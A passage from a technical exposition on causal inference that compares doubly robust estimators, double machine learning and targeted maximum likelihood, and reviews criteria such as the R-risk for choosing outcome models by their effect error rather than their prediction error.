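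The corrected estimate's bias is a product of two errors, but it is not always smaller than the plug-in's bias, because the plug-in's errors may cancel. Model A was 0.2 too high everywhere, so its errors cancelled and its plug-in estimate was exactly right. With the 4% propensity error from the table, the correction fixes half of the error in the untreated arm for people with $X=1$ and slightly overcorrects the treated arm. The errors no longer cancel, so the effect estimate is off by −0.05.

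### Cross-fitting and double machine learning

The formula for the bias assumes that the models were fixed before the analyst computed the residuals. Flexible models violate this assumption if they are fitted to the same people's data. Suppose a decision tree keeps splitting until every group contains one person. It reproduces every recorded outcome exactly, so the residuals and the correction are zero, and the supposedly doubly robust estimate is just the plug-in estimate. Less extreme overfitting shrinks the residuals.

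Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst divides the sample into, say, five parts, fits the outcome model and the propensity score on four of them, and computes the residuals and weights for people in the fifth. The analyst then repeats this for each of the other parts and averages the results. This way, the effect estimate uses the whole sample, but no one's outcome is used to fit the model that predicts it. The drawback is that each model is fitted on only 80% of the data.

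Double machine learning lets the analyst use almost any prediction method for the nuisance models, which are the models fitted only because the effect estimate needs them. It combines cross-fitting with a formula in which small errors in either nuisance model have no first-order effect on the estimate. The augmented estimator is one such formula, since halving the errors in both models cuts its bias to about a quarter.

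For a continuous treatment with a constant effect, the usual version predicts the treatment and the outcome separately from the covariates alone, then regresses the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. In the earlier example with 500 people, a ridge penalty chosen for prediction biased the effect estimate by 0.042. With the residual method, choosing the best penalty for each prediction leaves a bias of less than 0.0001 when the true effect is 0.10. The covariate predicts the treatment so strongly that the penalty barely shrinks its coefficient in the treatment model. The treatment residuals are then almost unrelated to the covariate, so errors in its coefficient in the outcome model add little bias.

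### Errors that line up across the two models

Cao tested this residual method in the simulation where generalized additive models predicted best but gave poor effect estimates. The treatment was continuous, with a true effect of 1. The table adds ordinary linear regression and compares XGBoost, a program for boosted decision trees, with and without cross-fitting. Prediction error is the mean squared difference from the true function on new data.

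| Nuisance models | Error for treatment | Error for outcome | Bias of effect | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.121 | 0.846 | 0.107 | 19% |
| Generalized additive models | 0.094 | 0.331 | 0.058 | 55% |
| XGBoost | 0.169 | 0.412 | −0.012 | 88% |
| XGBoost, cross-fitted | 0.191 | 0.470 | −0.006 | 93% |

The cross-fitted trees had the highest prediction error for the treatment but gave the best effect estimate and the best interval.

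The bias formula for this method explains why. Let $\delta_A$ and $\delta_Y$ be the errors in the predicted treatment and the predicted outcome, and $v$ the variance of the treatment among people with the same covariates, which is 1 in this simulation. Then

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{E[\delta_A\delta_Y]-\tau E[\delta_A^2]}{v+E[\delta_A^2]}$$

An error in predicting the treatment carries over into the predicted outcome, because the treatment affects the outcome. The second term in the numerator subtracts this carried-over error, which is harmless. The remainder is large when errors in predicting the treatment tend to occur at the same covariate values as errors in estimating the covariates' own influence on the outcome.

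The additive models missed the product of two covariates that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Their average cross-product $E[\delta_A\delta_Y]$ was 0.163 and their $E[\delta_A^2]$ was 0.094, which gives a predicted bias of (0.163 − 0.094)/1.094 = 0.063, close to the observed 0.058. The cross-fitted trees made larger errors, with a cross-product of 0.186, but their $E[\delta_A^2]$ was 0.191, so the two terms nearly cancelled. Prediction scores measure the size of the treatment and outcome errors separately, so they can't show how much the two overlap.

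Comparing the two versions of XGBoost isolates the effect of cross-fitting. Without it, the trees were fit to all the data and predicted new cases better, but the causal estimate's bias was twice as large. The trees had fit some of the noise in the outcomes and treatments of the same people whose residuals they were used to compute. Even with cross-fitting, the intervals were imperfect because the estimated standard errors were about 10% too small.

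Cao's design has a constant treatment effect and a product term that influences both treatment and outcome. Additive models omit that term, so the design is difficult for them. If the term had influenced only the outcome, the errors of the additive treatment and outcome models would have been much less aligned. The result therefore doesn't show that boosted trees are generally better.

### Targeted maximum likelihood

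Targeted maximum likelihood makes the correction inside the outcome model instead of adding it afterwards. The analyst fits an initial outcome model by any method, computes each person's inverse propensity weight, and adds it to the model as an extra variable. Its coefficient is chosen so that the weighted residuals sum to zero. The final estimate is the plug-in estimate from the adjusted model. *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) notes that statisticians often call the extra variable a "clever covariate".

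For untreated people in the two-model example, this variable is 50 when $X=1$ and 2 when $X=0$. Regressing Model B's residuals on it gives a coefficient of about −0.019. The adjustment lowers the untreated predictions by 0.96 for people with $X=1$ and by 0.04 for people with $X=0$, an average of 0.5. This removes the error in the average effect, but the individual predictions are still slightly wrong.

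The advantage over the augmented estimator is that the final predictions can stay within the outcome's possible range. If the outcome is death or survival, the analyst makes the adjustment on a logistic scale, which keeps every predicted risk between 0 and 1. The augmented estimator can return a risk below 0 or above 1 when a few residuals have very large weights.

*All models are wrong, but which are useful?* (Rudolph, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with simpler ones across thousands of randomly generated populations, each with a yes-or-no treatment and outcome and six covariates. Targeted maximum likelihood and a flexible tree model had much less bias than a logistic plug-in model or a simple propensity score method when samples were large and the relationships were complicated. In small, simple settings they did only slightly worse. But the simulations excluded populations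 in which some people had a very small chance of getting, or of not getting, the treatment, so the results don't apply to the settings where doubly robust estimators are most likely to fail.

### Can two wrong models be worse than one?

Kang and Schafer's paper is best known for simulating such a failure. They estimated a population mean when about half the outcomes were missing. Estimating the mean outcome under treatment is the same problem, because nobody observes that outcome for untreated people. Four independent normal variables determined the outcome and the chance of observing it, but the analyst saw only nonlinear transformations of them.

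An analyst would have had little reason for suspicion. In a typical sample the wrong outcome model had an $R^2$ of 0.81, and for each model the predictions from the wrong form had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the correct form. The table gives root mean squared errors over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people, where the true mean is 210:

| Models with the wrong form | Outcome regression only | Doubly robust |
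|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Outcome model | 1.72 | 1.75 |
| Propensity score | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Both | 1.72 | 157.21 |

The first three rows agree with the theory. In the last row, the doubly robust estimator is about 90 times worse than the plain regression. A few terrible samples account for much of this gap, but the median error was also worse, at 5.32 compared with 1.15. Kang and Schafer tried several other doubly robust estimators, and none beat the regression when both models were wrong. Adding the inverse propensity as an extra variable, which is an unbounded version of targeted maximum likelihood, gave a root mean squared error of about 230,000.

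In *Comment*, one of four comments the journal published alongside the paper, Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007) blamed highly variable weights and said that no single estimator should be expected to be reliable with them. In their rerun of the simulation, one person's weight should have been about 39, but the fitted propensity score made it about 17,000. Removing the two worst of the 1,000 samples cut the doubly robust estimator's variance from 6,854 to 890, still about 400 times the regression's.

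They also argued that the regression had done well by luck. They reversed the roles of the two groups, so that the analyst saw only the outcomes that had previously been missing. With both models wrong, the regression had a mean squared error of 26.6, compared with 11.5 for the standard doubly robust estimator and 8.9 for the best one.

An average effect requires both of these means. If the treatment does nothing, so that everybody's outcome is the same with or without it, subtracting the two biases gives the bias of the effect estimate:

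| Estimator, both models wrong | Bias, original | Bias, reversed | Bias of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −10 | +10 | −20 |
| Outcome regression | −0.83 | +4.97 | −5.80 |
| Doubly robust, weighted regression | −2.98 | +2.81 | −5.79 |
| Doubly robust, propensity score as a variable | −2.49 | +2.64 | −5.13 |

The weighted regression uses the inverse propensities as weights when fitting the outcome model, which keeps extreme weights from dominating the result. For an average effect, the more stable doubly robust estimators did about as well as the regression or slightly better, and all three removed most of the confounding but not all of it. Using two wrong models was worse than using one only when they were combined in less stable ways.

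Tan (2007), in *Comment*, adds that an outcome model's extrapolation errors stay hidden, while a propensity score's large weights make the uncertainty visible. But small absolute errors in the propensity score can greatly change the weights. For example, estimating a propensity of 0.01 as 0.001 multiplies that person's weight by ten.

Tan also changed one covariate in the simulation. The outcome regression then had an $R^2$ of about 0.99 among people with observed outcomes, but its predictions for the others were biased. In *Rejoinder* (2007), Kang and Schafer show that an analyst could have detected the bias by plotting the residuals against the estimated propensity score. The plot bends sharply where observed outcomes are rare. Adding a flexible curve in the propensity score to the outcome regression made it as accurate as Tan's doubly robust estimators.

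Other comments propose ways to limit the influence of large weights. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, suggest using the outcome regression alone for people with very small propensities and the doubly robust formula for everyone else. Kang and Schafer like this idea. They advise against removing the people with the largest weights, because those people provide the best available information about the missing outcomes.

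Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007), in *Comment*, replaced the logistic propensity model with boosted trees. They chose the number of trees that gave the best balance, meaning that the weighted covariates of people with observed outcomes looked most like the population's, instead of the number that best predicted who had an observed outcome. The standard doubly robust estimator then had an error 10% lower than the regression's, whereas with the logistic model its error had been 51 times as large. When they added an interaction that the outcome model left out, the trees reduced the error by 40%. Kang and Schafer reply that this comparison gave the analyst a flexible propensity model but no freedom to improve the outcome model, and that adding one obvious interaction to the regression nearly removed its bias.

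Kang and Schafer explain that outcome regression did well in their simulation because its predictions were too low in the middle and too high at the extremes, and these errors roughly canceled. They do not recommend relying on it alone. Their objection to using inverse weights routinely still holds, because an analyst can't know in advance whether both models are wrong. But the simulation is no reason to trust outcome regression either, because its errors canceled in only one of the two groups.

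### When only the propensity score can help

The case for using propensity scores is strongest when there are so many covariates, or such finely measured ones, that no two people have the same values. In *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*, Robins and Ritov (1997) considered studies whose designers know each person's chance of selection. They proved that any estimator that ignores these chances can fail badly, however large the sample, unless the analyst makes further assumptions about the outcome.

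Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*, illustrate the argument with a single covariate between 0 and 1. They divide its range into 100 times as many bins as there are people. The treatment has no effect on the outcome, but the chance of each is 0.9 in every other bin and 0.1 in the rest.

Almost no bin contains two people, so the analyst can't learn a person's chances from their neighbors. Unless the analyst knows the alternating pattern, the best prediction is the overall average for each group, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for the treated and 0.18 for the untreated. The plug-in estimate is therefore 0.64 instead of zero. More data don't help, because the bins get narrower as the sample grows. Cross-validation doesn't help either, because no learnable model predicts better.

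Weighting with the true propensities solves the problem. Half of the population is in bins where treated people have a weight of 1/0.9, and the other half is in bins where they have a weight of 10. The weighted mean outcome under treatment is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the mean without treatment is also 0.5, so the estimated effect is zero on average.

However, the propensities have to be known. An analyst who tried to estimate them would face the same jagged pattern and get about 0.5 for everybody. The doubly robust estimate would also be 0.64, because the errors in the two models line up perfectly. Aronow and colleagues conclude that without further assumptions, no estimator can guarantee a good answer in an observational study, even if the data contain every confounder. Real relationships are rarely this jagged, so the example is a worst case. But they also tested an easy case, in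 which both chances followed the same smooth curve. Doubly robust estimators built on random forests still had errors orders of magnitude larger than the others, apparently because the forests fitted the curve poorly.

In a randomized trial, the experimenter sets the propensities and so knows them. A cross-fitted augmented estimator is then unbiased whatever outcome model the analyst uses, so choosing that model for its predictions can affect the estimate's precision but can't bias it. Aronow and colleagues point out that the same would be true of recommender systems that assign treatments partly at random, but the operators seldom record the propensities.

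There are also limits on how much anyone can improve on doubly robust estimators in observational studies. Tan explains that if both nuisance models are correct, the augmented estimator has the lowest large-sample variance possible without restricting the form of either relationship. An estimator that relies on a correct outcome model can be more precise, but it loses that advantage and may be biased if the model is wrong. In 2024, Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis proved that if the analyst knows only how accurately some prediction method estimates the two nuisance functions, no estimator of the average effect has a better worst-case rate of error than the doubly robust one.

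Estimators that add further correction terms can sometimes do better if the analyst is willing to assume more, for instance that both functions are smooth to a known degree. Robins and colleagues describe a related family of estimators that remain consistent if any one of many models is correct, instead of one of two. These estimators often converge more slowly and so have wider intervals, which Robins and colleagues regard as a more honest measure of the uncertainty. When they wrote, nobody had tested these estimators, even in simulations.

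### A propensity score that predicts too well

Tuning the propensity score for prediction can also widen the confidence interval without removing any confounding. Suppose the measured confounders leave everyone with a 50% chance of treatment, but the data also contain a variable that has no effect on the outcome and splits people into those with a 2% chance and those with a 98% chance. Cross-validation will include this variable because it predicts treatment almost perfectly. Including it removes no confounding and raises the average inverse propensity from 2 to 25.5. If the outcome model is correct, the variance due to noise in the outcomes becomes almost 13 times as large, and the interval about 3.6 times as wide.

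*Doubly robust estimators for the average treatment effect under positivity violations* (2018) proves that the propensity score needs to adjust only for the outcome model's remaining error, so it can leave out variables that predict treatment but are unrelated to that error. In the example, the analyst could omit the extra variable and keep the weights at 2. But nobody observes the remaining error directly, and an analyst who removes a real confounder by mistake brings back bias. The balance criterion that Ridgeway and McCaffrey used avoids rewarding the propensity model merely for predicting treatment, but balancing every variable can still produce large weights.

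Weighting cannot correct for an unmeasured confounder. Suppose half of the population has an unrecorded trait that raises the outcome by 1. People with the trait have an 80% chance of treatment, the others have a 20% chance, and the treatment has no effect. Given the recorded data, the correct outcome model predicts 0.8 for treated people and 0.2 for untreated people, and the correct propensity score is 0.5 for everyone. The plug-in, weighted and doubly robust estimators all estimate an effect of 0.6.

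## Choosing the outcome model by a criterion aimed at the effect

A doubly robust estimator corrects an outcome model after the analyst has chosen it. The analyst can also choose the model differently, by scoring each candidate on its estimated error in the effect instead of its error in predicting outcomes. Several such scores exist, but they all need extra models, usually including a propensity score, and the analyst has to choose those models too.

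### Why nobody can cross-validate an effect

*A comparison of methods for model selection when estimating individual treatment effects* (Schuler, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2018) explains that analysts can't rank effect models on a held-out test set, as they do risk models, because the records contain only one of each person's two potential outcomes.

Prediction error also can't be computed for some methods, because they estimate the effect for each kind of person directly without predicting an outcome, and the records contain nothing to compare those estimates with. Curth and van der Schaar point out that an analyst who selects by prediction error has to leave these methods out, though one of them may be the best.

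Let $\tau(x)$ be the true effect among people with measured variables $x$, and let $\tau_f(x) = f(1,x) - f(0,x)$ be the effect that a candidate model $f$ implies. The analyst would like to minimize the effect risk $R_\tau$, the mean squared difference between the two. The scores below are meant to approximate this risk from observed data.

### Reweighting the prediction error

The smallest change to ordinary practice is to weight each squared prediction error by the inverse of the person's chance of the treatment they got:

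$$R_W(f) = E\left[\left(\frac{A}{\pi(X)} + \frac{1-A}{1-\pi(X)}\right)\big(Y - f(A,X)\big)^2\right] = \text{noise} + E\big[d_1(X)^2 + d_0(X)^2\big]$$

The weights cancel the propensities that gave rare cases little weight in plain prediction error, so errors in both arms now count equally for every kind of person. The effect risk is at most twice the excess on the right, and unlike the bound for plain prediction error, this bound doesn't loosen as overlap worsens.

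Reweighting the prediction error favors Model A, whose effect estimate was exactly right, over Model B, which predicted better but got the average effect wrong by 0.5. The reweighted excess error is 0.08 for A and 0.5 for B. With 1,000 held-out people and the correct weights, choosing the model with the lower reweighted error selects A in about 94% of samples.

But the score still squares each arm's error separately, so it doesn't reflect whether the errors cancel in the effect estimate. Model C, which is 0.1 too high with treatment and 0.1 too low without it, has a reweighted excess of 0.02 and scores better than A, although its effect estimate is off by 0.2. The estimated weights can also be badly wrong when propensities are small.

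### Comparing with a stand-in for the effect

Another approach builds a noisy stand-in for each person's missing effect and scores candidates against that. The simplest stand-in, or pseudo-outcome, is

$$Y^* = Y\left(\frac{A}{\pi(X)} - \frac{1-A}{1-\pi(X)}\right)$$

In the transplant data, half of the noncritical patients got a heart. A treated patient in that group who died has a pseudo-outcome of 2, an untreated patient who died has −2, and survivors have 0. Nobody's real effect is 2, but the values average to zero, which is the effect in that group. In general, the mean of $Y^*$ among people with the same $x$ is $\tau(x)$, so

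$$E\big[(Y^* - \tau_f(X))^2\big] = R_\tau(f) + \text{constant}$$

With unlimited data and correct propensities, this score would rank every candidate the same way the effect risk does. In real samples, noise can overwhelm the differences between candidates. For example, in a randomized trial with half the people in each arm, no treatment effect, an average outcome of 10 and a noise variance of 1, the pseudo-outcomes are around 20 for treated people and −20 for untreated people. If one candidate estimates the effect as 0 and another as 0.5, selecting by the score gives the correct one in only about 65% of samples of 1,000 people.

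Most of that noise comes from the level of the outcome, which has nothing to do with the effect. The doubly robust pseudo-outcome removes it by using residuals from an outcome model $h$:

$$Y^*_{DR} = h(1,X) - h(0,X) + \frac{A\,[Y-h(1,X)]}{\pi(X)} - \frac{(1-A)\,[Y-h(0,X)]}{1-\pi(X)}$$

If $h$ is correct, the variance of the stand-in falls from 404 to 4 in this trial, and the score almost always picks the right candidate.

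In *Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials Leveraging External Data*, Karlsson, De Bartolomeis and colleagues (2026) work out how much the choice of $h$ matters when the propensities are known. They split the score into the candidate's true squared error, a term shared by all candidates, and a noise term that has mean zero but differs between candidates. A poor $h$ can't bias the comparison, but it can add enough noise that the analyst picks the wrong candidate. Their bound on that noise grows with a weighted prediction error of $h$. For treated people the weight is $(1-\pi)/\pi$, so mistakes count most where treatment was rare. They therefore recommend choosing $h$ to minimize this weighted error.

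### The R-risk

Doutreligne and Varoquaux recommend a score that avoids dividing by propensities. It needs the propensity score and the mean outcome among people with the same measured variables, whatever treatment they got, written $\mu(x) = E[Y \mid X=x]$. The R-risk is

$$R_R(f) = E\Big[\big((Y-\mu(X)) - (A-\pi(X))\,\tau_f(X)\big)^2\Big]$$

It asks how well the candidate's effects explain why treated people did better or worse than average for people like them. To see what it measures, write the outcome as $Y = \mu_0(X) + A\,\tau(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero for every combination of $A$ and $X$. A share $\pi(X)$ of people with the same $X$ got the treatment, so $\mu(X) = \mu_0(X) + \pi(X)\,\tau(X)$. Subtracting gives

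$$Y - \mu(X) = (A-\pi(X))\,\tau(X) + \varepsilon$$

The quantity inside the square is therefore $(A-\pi)(\tau-\tau_f) + \varepsilon$. When it is squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes because $\varepsilon$ averages zero. The mean of $(A-\pi)^2$ among people with the same $X$ is $\pi(1-\pi)$, the variance of a yes-or-no variable. What remains is

$$R_R(f) = E\big[\pi(X)(1-\pi(X))\,(\tau(X)-\tau_f(X))^2\big] + E[\varepsilon^2]$$

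The last term is the same for every candidate, so the R-risk is the effect risk with a weight of $\pi(1-\pi)$ on each kind of person, plus a constant. In a randomized trial where everyone has the same chance of treatment, the weight is the same for everyone, and the R-risk ranks candidates exactly as the effect risk does.

Where overlap is poor, the weight is close to zero. It is 0.25 for people with a 50% chance of treatment and 0.0196 for people with a 98% chance. The table adds Model D to the earlier three models and scores all four in the population where half the people have a 50% chance of treatment ($X=0$) and half have a 98% chance ($X=1$). Each score is the amount above the lowest possible value.

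| Model | Errors in its predictions | Error in average effect | Effect risk | Prediction error | Reweighted error | R-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 too high everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0 |
| B | 1 too high for untreated people with $X=1$ | −0.5 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.1 too high treated, 0.1 too low untreated | +0.2 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| D | 0.3 too high for untreated people with $X=0$ | −0.15 | 0.045 | 0.023 | 0.045 | 0.011 |

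The R-risk is the only feasible score in the table that ranks A first. But it ranks B slightly ahead of D, even though B's effect risk is eleven times D's. It does so because B is wrong about people who almost always get the treatment.

The same weighting causes trouble when every candidate has the wrong form. In the earlier example of a misspecified model, a regression that assumed the same effect for everyone estimated the average effect as −0.07 instead of −0.5. Among models with a constant effect, −0.07 also minimizes the R-risk, so selecting by the R-risk would not have helped. A constant effect of −0.5, which gets the average exactly right, has an excess R-risk of 0.034, compared with 0.009 for −0.07.

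The R-risk also depends on its two nuisance models. If the propensity score is right, an error in $\mu$ adds the same amount to every candidate's expected score, so it doesn't change their ranking. An error in the propensity score is more serious. If the analyst estimates a 90% chance of treatment for people whose true chance is 98%, the R-risk is lowest for an effect about a quarter too small, even when $\mu$ is correct.

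### Doutreligne and Varoquaux's benchmark

Doutreligne and Varoquaux tested these scores on four collections of data for which they knew the true effects. One, called Caussim, was fully simulated, with random smooth curves for the outcome and the treatment and varying overlap. The other three used real health records and simulated some or all of the remaining data. Two of these came from data analysis competitions and one from records of twin births.

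For Caussim, the candidates were 120 ridge regressions on randomly chosen features, with six penalties and two ways of handling the treatment groups. For the other collections, they were 18 versions of boosted trees. The nuisance models combined ridge regression with boosted trees and were tuned by cross-validation. The last two columns of the table come from the version published in 2025 and show how much higher the selected model's effect risk was than the best candidate's.

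| Collection | Datasets | People in each | Chosen by R-risk | Chosen by squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caussim, strong overlap | 1,000 in all | varied | 1% | 10% |
| 2016 competition | 770 | 4,802 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2018 competition | 432 | 5,000 | 1% | 20% |
| Twins | 1,000 | 11,984 | 0.05% | 1% |

These are percentages of the squared error in the effect, so a 10% excess means a typical error about 5% larger. On several of these collections, choosing the model by its squared error would have made the estimated effect only a little worse. This may be partly because the candidates were 18 versions of the same boosted trees, which can't differ very much.

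On Caussim with strong overlap, reweighting the squared error didn't help, as the excess was still 10%. The simple weighted pseudo-outcome had an excess of 100%. Doutreligne and Varoquaux nevertheless report squared error as the worst score overall, because they mainly measure how well a score ranks all the candidates, not only how good its first choice is.

Every score did worse as the treated and untreated groups became less alike. On Caussim and the 2018 data, the rank correlation with the true ordering fell from 0.9 under strong overlap to 0.6 under weak overlap. A variant of the R-risk that divides by $A-\pi(X)$ deteriorated particularly badly, probably because that divisor can be close to zero. When effects were large compared with the ordinary variation in outcomes, the R-risk did worse than the reweighted error and the weighted pseudo-outcome. Doutreligne and Varoquaux call the R-risk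 a good default for analysts without prior knowledge, though not the best choice in every situation.

They also found that fitting the nuisance models on the same data as the candidates worked about as well as fitting them on separate data. Scores computed with estimated nuisance models were close to scores computed with the true ones.

### Why other comparisons found no winner

Curth and van der Schaar summarize two earlier benchmarks that disagree. Schuler and colleagues found that the R-risk did best overall. Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation*, found that no criterion was best on every dataset and that the R-risk didn't stand out. In Curth and van der Schaar's own simulations, no single criterion was best overall either, although scores based on pseudo-outcomes, among which they count the R-risk, generally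 seemed to do best.

The comparisons didn't test the same things. Mahajan and colleagues left out plain prediction error, and Schuler and colleagues worked before several of the other criteria existed. The candidates also differed, and a criterion can look good simply because it suits the candidates on offer. Curth and van der Schaar demonstrate this with a score that fits a second effect estimator $\tilde\tau$ on the validation data and treats it as the truth:

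$$E\big[(\tilde\tau(X) - \tau_f(X))^2\big]$$

This score tends to select candidates built like $\tilde\tau$, even when they aren't the best. If $\tilde\tau$ comes from a linear regression, for example, linear candidates have an advantage. Curth and van der Schaar call this congeniality bias, and found it strongest in this kind of score and weaker in scores based on pseudo-outcomes. A benchmark whose data suit linear models will therefore make a linear $\tilde\tau$ look like an excellent criterion.

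How much it helps to choose a model by a criterion aimed at the effect also depends on the data. Curth and van der Schaar chose among ten candidates, which combined five ways of estimating effects with either boosted trees or ridge regression. Criteria aimed at the effect improved most on prediction error in three situations: when treatment was randomized and the effect was complicated, when there was confounding and the effect was simple, and when linear models had the wrong form for the outcomes but the right form for the effect. Averaging over many simulated settings hides these differences, and the criterion with the best average can easily change with the settings included.

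Together, these studies give decent evidence that plain prediction error is a poor default criterion for choosing an outcome model to estimate effects that vary between people, and weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

### Criteria for a single average effect

The scores so far all measure how well a model estimates the effect for each kind of person. An analyst who wants only the average effect may reject a good model because of these scores, since errors for different kinds of people can cancel in the average.

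Rothenhäusler (2021), in *Model selection for estimation of causal parameters*, instead estimates the squared error of each candidate's final number. The method needs a benchmark estimate $\hat\tau_0$ that is approximately unbiased, even if it is imprecise. For a candidate estimate $\hat\tau_g$, the estimated error is

$$(\hat\tau_g - \hat\tau_0)^2 - \widehat{\text{Var}}(\hat\tau_g - \hat\tau_0) + \widehat{\text{Var}}(\hat\tau_g)$$

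The squared gap between the two estimates reflects both the candidate's bias and random variation in the gap. Subtracting the variance of the gap leaves an estimate of the squared bias, and adding the candidate's own variance gives its mean squared error.

In the 500-person example, the benchmark is the regression that includes the confounder $X$, and the candidate is the regression without it. Rothenhäusler's criterion chooses the regression without $X$ in about 71% of samples. This choice fits the criterion's aim, because that regression has the lower root mean squared error. In the ten-confounder version, dropping all ten improved the predictions but made the effect estimate much worse. The criterion would drop them in only about 12% of samples.

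The choice still depends on the data, so the ordinary confidence interval is wrong. Rothenhäusler derives intervals that account for the selection, but also warns that for some true values of the effect, selection can produce a larger error than always using the benchmark.

How well the criterion works depends heavily on the benchmark. If the benchmark omits a confounder, the criterion compares candidates with a biased estimate. If the benchmark is very noisy, the criterion can select bad candidates. Suppose the analyst uses the doubly robust estimate as the benchmark for Model B's plug-in estimate, with 1,000 people and the correct propensities. The plug-in estimate is off by 0.5, but because the benchmark's standard error is 0.23, the criterion still chooses the plug-in estimate in more than a fifth of samples.

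An older method by Alan Brookhart and Mark van der Laan computes the candidate estimate on one part of the data and the benchmark estimate on another, then averages the squared differences over several splits. Rothenhäusler shows that the newer criterion is at least as precise as this method in large samples.

Yifan Cui and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen developed a criterion for choosing the two nuisance models of a doubly robust estimator. If one of the models is correct, replacing the other shouldn't change the estimate much. They therefore choose the pair whose estimate changes least when either model is swapped for another candidate. In a simplified version of the earlier example, suppose the candidate outcome models are Model B and a correct one, and the candidate propensity scores put the untreated share among people with $X=1$ at 2% (correct) or 4%.

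| Outcome model | Untreated share | Error in effect | Largest change after one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 4% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 2% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model B | 4% | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the pair with both models correct gives the same estimate whichever model the analyst swaps. The analyst can compute the last column without knowing the true effect. However, if all the candidate models miss the same interaction, the estimates may barely change and still be wrong.

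In collaborative targeted learning, which van der Laan and Susan Gruber introduced in 2010, the analyst builds the propensity score for targeted maximum likelihood by adding variables one at a time. At each step the analyst adds the variable that most improves the adjusted outcome model, and uses cross-validation to decide when to stop. A variable that predicts treatment almost perfectly but has no bearing on the outcome doesn't improve that model, so it is usually left out, which keeps the weights moderate. However, the analyst judges improvement largely by the fit to observed outcomes, so the method can miss a confounder that barely predicts the outcome.

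### Who selects the selector's models?

Most of these criteria need at least one nuisance model, and analysts usually choose that model by how well it predicts. An analyst who replaces prediction error with the R-risk still has to use prediction error to choose $\mu$ and $\pi$.

This is less circular than it sounds because both models predict something the records contain for everyone, the outcome or the treatment. Held-out data can therefore check them in a way they can't check an effect. In a randomized trial the propensities are known, so a poor nuisance model only adds noise.

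In observational data, choosing by R-risk can lead to the wrong candidate. If the candidates all have constant effects, minimizing the R-risk is the same calculation as double machine learning's regression of outcome residuals on treatment residuals, so it has the same bias. In Cao's simulation, the true effect was 1 and the best-predicting models had correlated errors. An analyst who computed the R-risk with those models would find it lowest at an effect of about 1.06, and so would rank a candidate with that effect above one that was exactly right.

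Applied researchers mostly accept this. *Climate Variability Modulates the Impact of Price Spikes on Food Insecurity* (Cerdà-Bautista, Sitokonstantinou and colleagues, 2026) used double machine learning on monthly data from 222 regions in sub-Saharan Africa. In regions where El Niño tends to suppress vegetation, a spike in food prices raises the share of people in crisis-level food insecurity by an estimated 5.4 percentage points the following month (95% interval 2.2 to 8.1).

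For each nuisance model, they compared three kinds of tree ensemble and chose the one that scored best on held-out blocks of months. The chosen outcome model had an $R^2$ of 0.394. The chosen treatment model had an AUC of 0.637, where the AUC is the chance that the model gives a random treated case a higher probability of treatment than a random untreated one. They call this tuning "a practical choice" and cite Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen for more targeted criteria.

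The AUC is not well suited to this purpose because it depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged but alter the treatment residuals and therefore the effect estimate. Doutreligne and Varoquaux used the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, which is lowest when the probabilities themselves are right. Cross-fitting also matters a lot here, because the selected models scored 0.786 and 0.982 on the data used to fit them.

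Cerdà-Bautista and colleagues compare several estimators. For the same regions, a linear regression gave 4.1 points and inverse probability weighting gave 7.1, and all the intervals excluded zero. The direction of the effect therefore depends less on the method than its size does. These estimates cover only the 56% of observations with an estimated chance of a price spike between 20% and 80%, and estimating that chance requires another propensity model. The paper reports prediction scores for all three kinds of ensemble, but effect estimates only for the selected models. Reporting the effect under the rejected models as well would show readers how much the choice mattered.

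*Anthropogenic landscapes and vector-borne disease dynamics*, a study of land use and disease in Colombia, calls it a "central requirement" of double machine learning that the algorithms "must perform as accurately as possible". The researchers compared ten configurations of boosted trees to find the best predictor for each of three diseases. They reason correctly that a model too simple to capture the confounders leaves bias in the estimated effect, but the best predictor doesn't necessarily leave the least bias.

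## When better prediction does improve the effect estimate

Choosing the outcome model that predicts best often gives a good effect estimate. In a randomized trial, this choice can't bias a suitably built estimate. In several large comparisons without randomization, the models that predicted better also gave better effect estimates.

### Randomized treatment

A cross-fitted doubly robust estimate has no bias in a randomized trial, because its bias is a product of two errors and the propensity error is zero. The choice of outcome model therefore affects only the width of the interval. If everyone has the same chance $p$ of treatment, the variance of the estimate is approximately

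$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V + E\left[\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1-p}{p}}\;d_1(X)+\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}}\;d_0(X)\right)^2\right]\right)$$

where $V$ is the same for every outcome model. With half the people in each arm, the second term is the mean of $(d_1+d_0)^2$, which is never more than four times the excess squared prediction error. A low prediction error therefore guarantees that the model adds little variance.

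Suppose 1,000 people take part in such a trial, the effect is constant, the covariates contribute 9 to the variance of the outcome and noise contributes 1. An outcome model that ignores the covariates gives a standard error of 0.20. A model that captures two thirds of their contribution gives 0.13, and a perfect model gives 0.063. Going from the first model to the last reduces the standard error as much as making the sample ten times larger would, and all three estimates are unbiased. Model C predicted better than Model A but put the plug-in estimate off by 0.2. Here, the residual correction removes that bias, and Model C's errors in the two arms have opposite signs, so it adds no variance.

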